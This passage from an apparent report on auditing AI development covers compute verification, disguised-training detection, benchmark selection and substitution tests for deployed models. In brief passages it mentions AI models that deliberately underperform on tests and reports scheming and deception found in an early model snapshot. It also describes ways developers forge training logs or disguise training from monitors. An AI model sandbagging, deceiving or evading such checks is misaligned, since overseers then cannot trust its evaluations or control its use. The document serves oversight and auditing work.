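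A fixed tolerance can also become too loose. Late in training, a whole segment may move the weights by less than the tolerance, so a developer could skip the segment and still pass. *SciCheck* avoids this by dividing the error by the distance the weights moved during the segment.

A failed comparison can have an innocent cause, such as a software update or a faulty chip. The auditor should rerun the segment on the same chip model and software version. If the mismatch remains much larger than in neighbouring segments, the developer has to explain what data and code it really used.

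### Proofs of training and their forgeries

The idea of checking a few transitions between checkpoints is older than compute regulation. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) combined it with hashed training data and noted that checking more transitions takes more computation but gives better assurance. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) developed a fuller method, partly to let developers prove that they own a model, since only whoever trained it should have the complete log.

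Their verifier first checks the initial weights. If the run started from an earlier model, the verifier asks for the proof of that model's training. This matters for compute totals because inherited weights can hide most of the compute that went into a model. The verifier then repeats the largest updates in each epoch, up to a fixed budget. Large updates are a sensible place to look for a fabricated jump, but a developer can work out in advance which ones the verifier will choose, which *SciCheck* prevents with a random draw.

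*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* both showed that a dishonest prover could produce logs that pass the check without doing the training they describe. A log that passes is therefore good evidence only against forgeries the verifier can detect. According to Baker and colleagues, testing for data and code designed to fool partial re-runs is still an open research problem.

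*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the method to check compliance with rules on large training runs. The developer keeps a transcript of the training settings, the order of the data and a series of checkpoints. The chips also save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory. Inspectors can ask for a transcript that explains each snapshot, so leaving a whole run out of the records is risky. Repeating all the training would take as much computation as the original, so the inspectors repeat only selected segments.

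Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, in which a developer shows which data produced a model. The method relies on the tendency of models to temporarily memorize recent training data unusually well. An auditor can test a checkpoint on the data listed for the preceding training segment, and weak memorization suggests that the developer never used that data. In the experiments, the checks caught all the attacks then known from proof-of-learning research. But because memorization is a statistical signal, a few undeclared examples among billions would be much harder to find than a missing dataset.

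All of these methods require someone to handle the developer's weights and data. Rival governments would need a computing cluster that both trust. A domestic auditor could repeat the segments on the developer's own machines to keep the weights and data on site, but those machines might return the recorded answer without rerunning the computation. The auditor should at least choose the machines, install the software and disconnect them from the network.

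### Accounting for the remaining chip time

Re-running can confirm every declared job and still miss a secret one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting as a way to address this problem. The operator registers everything its chips do, a verifier checks the register, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation.

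Suppose the operator of a cluster of 10,000 H100s can account for how the chips were used on 28 days out of 34. In the other six days, the cluster could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation, or 5 × 10²⁴ at peak speed. Both figures are below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but five such gaps at 40% utilisation would together reach it, so the auditor has to carry unexplained hours forward from one period to the next.

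The register must also give the right duration for each job. An operator could report that a job took ten days when it took six, and use the chips for something else during the other four. If a sample of the job runs much faster on the same hardware than the reported duration implies, the auditor should ask the operator to explain the difference.

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter can provide an independent check on what the chips computed, but the check is limited because the energy per operation varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on Nvidia A100 chips, depending mostly on the number format. An operator could run the declared work using less energy per operation and use the energy saved for hidden work, keeping the metered total consistent with an honest run.

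They calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could fail to exclude, as a share of what the chip can do in the declared format. They assumed that the verifier knows the declared work ran in 16-bit arithmetic, where an operation costs 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. Hidden 8-bit operations can cost as little as 0.51. If the declared work uses a share *h* of the chip's capacity, the hidden work can be no more than the smaller of two limits:

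- energy: *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26
- capacity: 2 × (1 − *h*)

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the chip's idle power, and the 2 comes from the A100 doing 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. The worst case is at *h* = 0.42, where both limits are about 1.16. A meter might therefore miss more hidden operations than the chip could perform in 16-bit arithmetic over the whole period. That figure assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once, which may be impossible. In a test, runs with hidden work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity used the same energy as runs without hidden work, so the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

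Re-running the declared work to measure its energy use would lower the upper limit to 0.34, but only if the auditor also knows the chip's clock speed. Without it, the limit stays near 1, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to observe the clock from outside. Under further assumptions, including that the hidden work resembles language-model computations they measured, the limit falls to 0.059. They have not extended the result to newer chips or whole clusters. If it held for 10,000 H100s, 5.9% of the chips' 16-bit peak would still amount to 10²⁵ operations in about 200 days.

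### Telling training from inference

Power readings can also show what kind of work a chip is doing. Inference uses only the forward pass, while training also runs a backward pass and updates the weights. Much of the update is spent moving data in memory, so the chip's power draw briefly dips. In a large training cluster, the chips also pause together to exchange results.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier to separate training from everything else. It was right 98.2% of the time. They then alternated between inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier, until they had 20 families of disguise. On families left out of its training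 examples, the classifier averaged 95.2%. The average was 92.2% when the test included disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, and it detected only 43–87% of those disguises.

The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, although the largest machines tested had only eight chips. This is encouraging for cloud providers, which need to classify customers' jobs before they can add up the computing used by a training run split across several jobs. But the classifier's false-alarm rate was about 3%. If that rate applied to every half-minute of monitoring, a chip never used for training would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. An auditor should therefore act only on alarms that persist or appear on many chips at once.

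An owner who controls a chip's software can forge its readings, though a customer who rents the chip usually can't alter them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided relying on these readings by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. It also caught at least 99% of disguised training for three of four unfamiliar disguise methods.

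The fourth disguise mixed inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters. Detection fell to 48–88%, depending on the model, but rose to at least 98% when Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule based on the power dip during weight updates. Rahman and Tajdari's hardest case also involved LoRA. The difficulty of detecting LoRA matters more for finding undeclared fine-tuning than for finding a frontier pre-training run, because LoRA restricts what a model can learn. Each of the four disguises reduced training speed, by between 28% and 69%.

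Both classifiers learned from examples of training, and such classifiers can fail on unfamiliar work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings. One classified all of the declared prompt processing as training. The other did so only 2.4% of the time but missed one disguised training run completely.

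Kimpson's own method needs no examples of training. The auditor records the chip's current while it does the declared work, and a monitor then raises an alarm if the current differs from that recording. In tests on one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for nearly all of that time, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip is uncertain. The model was small, the disguises were not designed to defeat this monitor, and the tests did not include diluted LoRA. Non-AI work also triggers the alarm, so an alarm indicates only that the work was undeclared.

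Someone can also corrupt the recordings. If they omit a declared type of work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms and the auditor notices, but contamination can go unnoticed. When Kimpson added 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one disguised run entirely and raised no extra alarms on honest work. It still caught more than 99% of undisguised training, so a simple test with undisguised training would not have revealed the problem. The auditor has to supervise the recordings, spread them over several days, and test the monitor with work that closely resembles the declared kind.

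One power meter for a whole building would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a data centre whose chips alternate between computing and communicating about once a second. Its detection method follows this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. In the simulation, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second.

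Only one of the eight simulated disguises, extreme variation in the amount of work per training step, hid most five-minute periods of training. Even then, the method caught at least 87% of runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, this disguise required 93–267% more compute to train an equally good model. An operator could also flatten the signal with batteries, and the auditor would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips. Some inference follows a regular cycle and could cause false alarms. Nobody has tested the method on a real data centre.

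| Study | What it measures | Without disguise | With disguise | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings reported by the chip | 98.2% accuracy | 92.2% average on unfamiliar disguises; 43–87% on the hardest | Nine chip models, up to eight chips at once |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in one chip's power cables | 97% accuracy | At least 99% for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule | One H200 |
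| Kimpson | Current compared with recordings of declared work | 100% of ordinary training | All 188 hidden episodes | One H200, one small model |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole data centre | At least 96% in five minutes | At least 87% of the hardest runs in a day | Simulation |

### Network taps, bandwidth limits and built-in enforcement

Power sensors are one of six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe. The other two technical layers are security features built into the chips and network taps, which copy the data passing between chips. The remaining three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to be possible to get around until there is substantial further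 research. The layers that rely on people could start sooner, but their effectiveness depends on how many staff know about a violation and how loyal those staff are.

Network taps have had less testing than power sensors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that hashes and timestamps all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The operator must later show that its declared jobs account for the recorded traffic. The device stores fingerprints of the traffic, so the operator can keep the content private until an inspector asks about a particular job. There appear to be no published figures on how accurately network traces can distinguish training from inference.

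A bandwidth limit restricts what the chips can do, so the auditor has less to detect. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow connection to the outside. The connection can carry the text of questions and answers, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when they train a model together. One such group of H100s would need more than six years at 40% utilisation to perform 10²⁵ operations. Scher and Thiergart considered the limit feasible with small changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access but not the operator's code.

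Training methods that need little communication weaken this approach. Suppose the 128 chips generate 256,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, which takes about 8 megabits per second to send. At that speed, the 320-gigabyte update from the earlier example would take almost four days to send, but about 36 minutes with 150-fold compression. Groups that exchange updates only occasionally could tolerate that delay. An inspector would therefore have to check what crosses the connection, or at least whether the volume matches the declared number of answers.

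Enforcement would be stronger with a secure processor beside each AI chip. FlexHEG, one such design that Scher and Thiergart discuss, could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control which other chips the AI chip may communicate with. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one version could be ready in less than two years and added to existing chips. In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari still treated trustworthy hardware as a condition to be met, since their method needs readings that the owner cannot forge.

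| Method | What it can catch | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial re-running | False claims about declared work | Weights, data and code, on trusted machines | Protocols exist, but forgery remains a problem |
| Power sensors | Undeclared or disguised training | Power cables or the building's supply | Laboratory tests and simulations |
| Network taps | Traffic that declared work doesn't explain | Links between chips or at the site's boundary | Designs |
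| Bandwidth limits | Prevent ordinary training across groups of chips | Physical control of network connections | Near, but weaker against low-communication training |
| Secure processors beside chips | Work that doesn't match the declaration; can also block it | New or modified hardware | In development |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Staff, with legal protection | Available now |

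Scher and Thiergart wrote with hostile governments in mind, but they note that more access can often replace missing technology. A domestic auditor with a legal right to enter, read job logs and question engineers can do much of this work today. The auditor can re-run random segments, compare declared chip-hours with the scheduling software's records, and put a current probe on a few machines.

None of these methods covers a cluster the auditor doesn't know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that classifying chip activity would give high confidence in compliance with research restrictions only if it covered virtually all relevant clusters, because inference needs relatively few chips. The 34 secret sites in Rahman's simulation would have no power meter or job log until inspectors found them.

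## Checking that the required evaluation was the one carried out

A developer can run a genuine evaluation that is not the one a rule requires. It may test a different version of the model from the one it releases, allow only a few minutes per task, or publish one favourable result out of many. Auditors can compare the weights and chip logs that training leaves, but an evaluation often leaves only a score, which means little unless they know the conditions that produced it.

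### The conditions behind a score

| Condition | What the auditor records | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Which one the testers used, and when | The developer trained the released model further |
| Configuration | Safeguards on or off, standing instructions to the model, sampling settings | A refusal looks like inability |
| Tools and prompting effort | Software and internet access, fine-tuning, hours spent on prompts | A poorly equipped model looks weak |
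| Attempts | Tries per task, and how the score combines them | One try hides what five would achieve |
| Test set | The exact questions, and whether training data contained them | The model has memorized the answers, or the questions are too easy |
| Time allowed | Limits on the model's work and on the testers' schedule | The model or the testers stop too early |
| Results reported | Every run, including abandoned ones | The developer publishes only the run it likes |

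The number of attempts can greatly change a result. If a model solves a task on 10% of attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Evaluators call this measure pass@5, and Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes its use in developers' tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Both figures are correct, but the 41% applies to users such as hackers, who find out at once whether an attack has worked, and the 10% to users who can't tell a good answer from a bad one.

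Prompting effort is harder to check. Evaluators try to draw out a model's full ability with better prompts, extra tools or fine-tuning, which they call *elicitation*. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a set-up that worked well on last year's model may understate what this year's can do. An auditor can ask how much staff time and compute went into elicitation, and whether scores were still rising when the work stopped.

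### Testing with and without safeguards

Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 dangerous tasks with its safeguards off and 3 with them on. The first result measures what someone could do with the model after stealing the weights or getting around the filters, while the second measures how well the safeguards protect against the methods the testers tried. A developer that reports only the second result hides how much depends on the safeguards, and one that reports only the first gives no evidence that they work.

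A low score with safeguards on is also ambiguous, because the model may have refused tasks it could do. If a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves half of the rest, it scores 30%, although its ability is probably closer to 50%. The auditor can check for this by reading the transcripts and counting the refusals.

Developers often measure capability by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which they have trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. This is a separate checkpoint, so the auditor has to confirm that it received the same capability training as the released model. If the developer made it in March and then gave the main model two more months of programming training, the March scores understate the released model's programming ability. Running both versions on harmless tasks, which neither should refuse, shows whether they are equally capable.

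The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for complying with the EU AI Act, asks for both kinds of test. Developers must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers have fully elicited its capabilities. They must also give evaluators enough engineering support to fix software bugs and refusals that would lower the capability estimate. The code is voluntary, but EU regulators will presume that a developer who follows it complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

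### The Llama 4 Maverick entry

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their comparisons. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download, and advertised an LMArena score of 1417, which put it in second place.

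Maverick's LMArena score belonged to a version that the public could not download. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers found a note in Meta's own materials saying that it had entered an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, "optimized for conversationality". A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions.

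In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was a customised model. It also released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review, promised to add the downloadable version, and tightened its policies. By 12 April the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), which cautioned that the differences between scores are often marginal.

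This swap broke no explicit rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not forbid customised versions and that Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the entry's name. But Meta did not state that the result did not apply to the model people could download. A regulator with the rules LMArena had at the time would have had little to enforce.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He told the *Financial Times* this as he was leaving to found his own company, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. If he is right, an auditor would have needed to check which checkpoint produced each score in the announcement.

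### Picking the best of many variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines how developers choose the versions they enter. It uses about two million LMArena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before the Llama 4 release and 10 from Google, based on a sample of comparisons collected between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on LMArena's leaderboard for image tasks. Developers did not have to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release.

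Choosing the highest score produces a gain even when no variant is better than the others. Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good variants, and chance moves each score away from the same true value. If *x* is a distance above the true value, counted in standard deviations (the usual measure of random spread), the chance that all 27 scores fall below *x* is:

P(best score < *x*) = Φ(*x*)²⁷

Here Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single score falls below *x*, assuming a normal distribution. A single variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard deviations above its true value. For the best of 27, the chance is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the best of 27 scores is 2.0 standard deviations above the true value. The average excess is 0.6 standard deviations for two variants, 1.5 for ten and 2.2 for fifty, so the first few extra variants increase it the most.

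The size of that gain in points depends on the noise. A simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts it at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread and no LMArena data. LMArena's own analysis puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Dividing 11 by 2.2 implies noise of about 5 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 10 points.

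Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site, entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit this noise by choosing the higher score. The ranges extend about 20 points either way. If they are 95% intervals, this suggests a standard deviation of about 10. With that much noise, the best of 27 copies would gain about 20 points.

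Two variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. Part of such a gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good, which is true if the developer then releases that model. LMArena first replied to the paper that it publishes a score only for the model a developer makes public. Willison objected that developers could still submit dozens of variants and quietly drop all but the one they release. Maverick's launch score did not meet even LMArena's condition, because Meta never made the variant that earned it available for download.

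New votes remove the bias because they are independent of the luck that led the developer to choose the variant. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Singh and colleagues want a ban on withdrawing scores and a published limit on the number of variants tested at a time, for example three. A limit of three would reduce the gain to about 0.8 standard deviations. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic.

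Private entries also give developers the questions that users ask. Singh and colleagues raised the share of LMArena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model, so the result may not carry over to LMArena's live votes. But many safety evaluations are also fixed sets, so an auditor should search the training data for the test questions and for "canary strings", unique text that test authors insert to make copies easy to find.

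### When a low score is worth more

A high score helps a developer on a leaderboard, but under a safety rule it often triggers duties, so the developer can benefit from reporting its lowest run instead of its highest. Suppose a model's true success rate on a test of 200 dangerous tasks is 50%. Chance gives each run a standard deviation of up to 3.5 percentage points, so the lowest of 27 runs would be about 43% on average. If the developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards at 45% or above, the developer would avoid them by reporting only that run.

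The EU code creates incentives of this kind. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model if, among other conditions, it scores no higher on suitable benchmarks, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer then doesn't need to have outside evaluators test the model or publish a summary of its safety report. The code's security commitments also don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

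The developer usually chooses the benchmarks as well. If the new model and the reference model are equally capable, the new one will score lower on about ten of 20 benchmarks by chance. Publishing only those ten makes it look weaker overall. The auditor can prevent this by naming the benchmarks before anyone has seen the results. The developer can also choose tests that are so easy that two strong models both do well, or so hard that both fail, and either kind hides a real increase in ability.

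A model may also score low because its developer has tuned it to underperform or because the model itself is inclined to underperform. The European Commission's chapter requires developers to use methods that minimise this risk.

### Versions, changes and time under the EU code

The code defines "model" to cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. A developer therefore can't meet its commitments by testing only the most heavily protected version. Its report to the EU's AI Office must describe the versions on the market, explain how testers elicited the model's behavior, and contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risk. The developer has some discretion over which results count as relevant, so an auditor should ask for the results it left out.

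The report must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples show what a test looks like but are too few to check it. If software errors spoiled 10% of the transcripts, a random set of five would include none of the spoiled ones 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and the developer must keep a detailed description of its evaluations for at least ten years after releasing the model.

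Under the code, a developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially undermines its safety case must complete a new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. The code's examples of such changes are further training, access to additional tools, and more computation per answer. The developer may reuse the parts of the old assessment that still apply. It must also update the report for its most capable models every six months, unless the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed or another exception applies. The code is considerably more specific than California's undefined term "substantially modified", but the developer still judges first whether a change is material.

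Evaluators need enough time as well as the right version of the model. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, including the time to design, debug and analyse the tests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had about three weeks (roughly 15 business days) with OpenAI's o3 before its release in April 2025. The code did not exist then, but the comparison gives an idea of how much more time developers would have to allow. An auditor can count the days of access from when the evaluators' accounts first worked, leaving out any days when the model was unavailable or the developer replaced it.

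The kind of access affects what evaluators can find in that time. With "black-box" access they can only send questions and read answers, while "white-box" access lets them examine the model's internals. The code lists access to these internals, the model's written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate to the test. If the developer searches early but finds no qualified outside evaluator, it may go ahead without one and allow for the extra uncertainty. The auditor should then ask to see the public call for evaluators and the replies.

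### When testing an earlier checkpoint is defensible

Outside evaluators often receive a checkpoint that the developer is still training, because waiting for the final one would leave them no time. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model in May 2025, describes such a case. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found so much scheming and deception in an early snapshot that it advised against releasing that snapshot. Anthropic attributed much of this behaviour to the snapshot following its instructions too readily, and wrote that it had largely fixed the problem before release.

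Testing the snapshot was worthwhile because it gave Anthropic an outside warning while there was still time to act. Anthropic was also honest about the test, since the card identified the version Apollo had tested. But the snapshot's results could not show that the released model was safe. The evidence for the improvement came from Anthropic's own tests, and a short retest by Apollo would have provided independent evidence.

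An earlier checkpoint is a reasonable substitute in a capability evaluation if later training added little capability. The auditor can test this by running both checkpoints on a set of related tasks that are inexpensive to run. If the scores agree within the noise, repeating a month of expert testing would probably add little information. If the final model scores higher, the old result is at best a lower estimate of its ability. Where a developer has tested several checkpoints, reporting the highest dangerous-capability score among them is the cautious choice.

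Results about behaviour are less likely to apply from one version of a model to another, because a small amount of training can change whether the model refuses, lies or follows instructions. Results about safeguards are also less likely to apply, because safeguards depend on filters and settings outside the weights. For both, the auditor should insist on tests of the final version in its final configuration.

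### A checklist for the auditor

Repeating an evaluation corrects a selected score but rarely proves that anyone selected it. In the example with 200 tasks, a re-run would give about 50% where the developer reported 43%. Two unselected runs would differ by nearly 10 points or more about 5% of the time, so a 7-point gap doesn't prove selection. More re-runs would establish the true rate, but the reported score could still have been low by chance. If five separate evaluations all came out that low, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Otherwise, auditors need to look for evidence of selection in the logs, which show how many runs there were.

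NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, has published a best-practice document for automated evaluations that covers planning the protocol, running elicitation experiments, tracking results and debugging. An auditor can build these into four requirements:

1. Before testing, the developer registers a dated plan with the auditor. It names the checkpoint by its hash, and fixes the configuration, tools, attempts, test set, time limits, scoring rule and the score that triggers further duties. The developer may change the plan later, but only with a dated reason. (Proving that a result came from those weights takes further cryptography or secure hardware.)
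2. The developer keeps full logs of every run, including failed and abandoned ones, with transcripts. The auditor compares the number of runs with the computing bill for the period, since a missing run still used chips.
3. The auditor picks a random sample of tasks after the developer has submitted its results, and re-runs them on the registered checkpoint. The re-runs include some with safeguards off and some with them on. Where the fresh score differs from the reported one, the fresh score counts.
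4. The developer repeats a short set of tests whenever it changes the weights, the tools, the standing instructions, the safeguards or the computation allowed per answer. A change larger than the noise triggers the full evaluation before release. So does a serious incident or a better elicitation method, even if the model is the same, though by then the model may already be in use. Whether the public service is running the registered model at all is a separate statistical question.

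## Testing whether the deployed model is the evaluated one

A hash can identify the weights that evaluators tested, but it doesn't show which weights a public service is running. An outside auditor can only send prompts through the service's API (the interface that other programs use) and read the answers. To decide whether the service runs the evaluated model, the auditor compares these answers with those from an authentic copy, called the reference model. Some tests need only recorded answers from the reference model.

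The auditor collects many answers from the deployed model and the evaluated one, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same model. Comparing a single pair of answers doesn't work, because models generate text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but answers can vary even when it is zero, because chips round numbers differently depending on what else they are processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 attempts at temperature zero.

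### What a difference can mean

The service may be using a different model, usually a cheaper one. The safety evaluation then describes a model that the public isn't using.

A provider may also have fine-tuned the evaluated model or added hidden instructions to every prompt. The model may then keep its abilities but stop refusing dangerous requests, so these changes can matter as much for safety as replacing the model entirely.

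A quantised model stores each weight with fewer bits. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but 35 at 4 bits, so it needs fewer chips. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with their 8-bit versions and found mostly similar scores. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B's score fell only from 78.2% to 77.8%, though the smaller Llama 3 8B's score fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics test. The paper suggests that quantisation might also affect safety but didn't measure this. An auditor should ask for the refusal tests to be repeated on the quantised version.

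Moving a model to new chips or software leaves its weights unchanged and is usually harmless. But Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that stopped the model from choosing the most likely tokens. The bug went undetected for weeks and caused obvious errors in code, as well as Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts. An honest mistake like this can also make an evaluation a poor guide to how the deployed model behaves.

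### Comparing samples of text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a test for this problem based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of samples are. It has four steps:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and the reference model, several times each.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the auditor measures similarity by counting the positions where both have the same token.
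3. The auditor averages this similarity among the reference answers, among the service's answers, and between the two groups.
4. The auditor adds the two averages within groups and subtracts twice the average between groups.

In symbols:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here *y* and *y′* are answers from the reference model's distribution P, *z* and *z′* are answers from the service's distribution Q, *k* is the similarity of two answers, and E is the average. Suppose two answers from the same distribution match at 12 positions on average. If answers from different distributions also match at 12, the result is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If they match at only 11, the result is 12 + 12 − 22 = 2.

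Even when the models are the same, random variation in the answers keeps the MMD from being exactly zero, so the auditor can shuffle the answers between the groups and recalculate it, perhaps 1,000 times. If the auditor flags the service only when the real MMD exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the false-alarm rate is about 5%.

Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts based on Wikipedia text, with ten answers to each, for a total of 250 queries per audit. Its median power (how often it flags a real substitution) was 77.4% for models that were quantised or had a hidden statistical watermark in their text. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but its power fell to about 75% for some pairs within the Llama family.

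The MMD test needs only text, so it also works for models whose weights are secret. The auditor can supervise the recording of reference answers during the evaluation and compare them with the deployed service's answers months later. The prompts should stay confidential, because a provider that recognises them could treat them differently from ordinary requests.

### Comparing token probabilities

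Some APIs also report the probability that the model assigned to each token. The auditor can run the same text through the reference model and compare the probabilities. If the service reports 62% for a token and the reference model gives 61%, the difference may be only rounding, but repeated gaps of 20 percentage points would suggest different weights.

Cai and colleagues consider comparing token probabilities the strongest software test because it can reveal quantisation and small changes between versions, but they found that the same weights gave slightly different probabilities on different chips and software. They compared sample answers and didn't estimate error rates, so an auditor has to measure the normal variation before using the test. Auditors may also be unable to get the probabilities they need. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers they listed returned none, and the others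 returned them for at most 20 candidate tokens at each position.

### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, developed a test that needs only text from the service, though the auditor must have the reference model's weights. It works as follows:

1. The auditor sends 100 different prompts to the service, once each, and generates 100 answers to each prompt with the reference model.
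2. The reference model ranks the possible tokens at each position from most to least likely. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. Three tokens ranked 1, 1 and 8 would score (0 + 0 + 2.08) ÷ 3 = 0.69.
3. For each prompt, the auditor calculates *r*, the share of reference answers that score lower than the service's answer. A tie counts as a random fraction.
4. If the models are the same, the 100 values of *r* should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor measures any unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

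ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and r₍ᵢ₎ is the *i*th smallest value of *r*. With 100 prompts, perfectly even values of *r* would run from 0.005 to 0.995 in steps of 0.01, and ω² would be about 0.0008. ω² exceeds about 0.46 in only 5% of audits of honest providers, so the auditor flags the service above that level.

The prompts can be ordinary user questions, and none needs repeating, so a provider would find the audit hard to distinguish from normal traffic.

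Zhu and colleagues replaced between 0% and 100% of the answers with answers from a substitute and averaged the test's detection power over that range. For three models quantised to 4 bits, average power was 39–64%, compared with 21–63% for the MMD test. For two of the three 8-bit versions it was about 5%, no better than flagging at random with a 5% false-alarm rate. Hidden instructions that made a model ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, with average power of 86–90%. This is encouraging for safety auditors, since the changes the test misses are probably among the less dangerous ones.

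The false-alarm rate can exceed 5% when the genuine model runs on different hardware. When Zhu and colleagues ran the genuine models on another type of Nvidia chip, their test wrongly flagged them 6–9% of the time, and the MMD test did so 8–14% of the time.

### Why subtle substitution gets through

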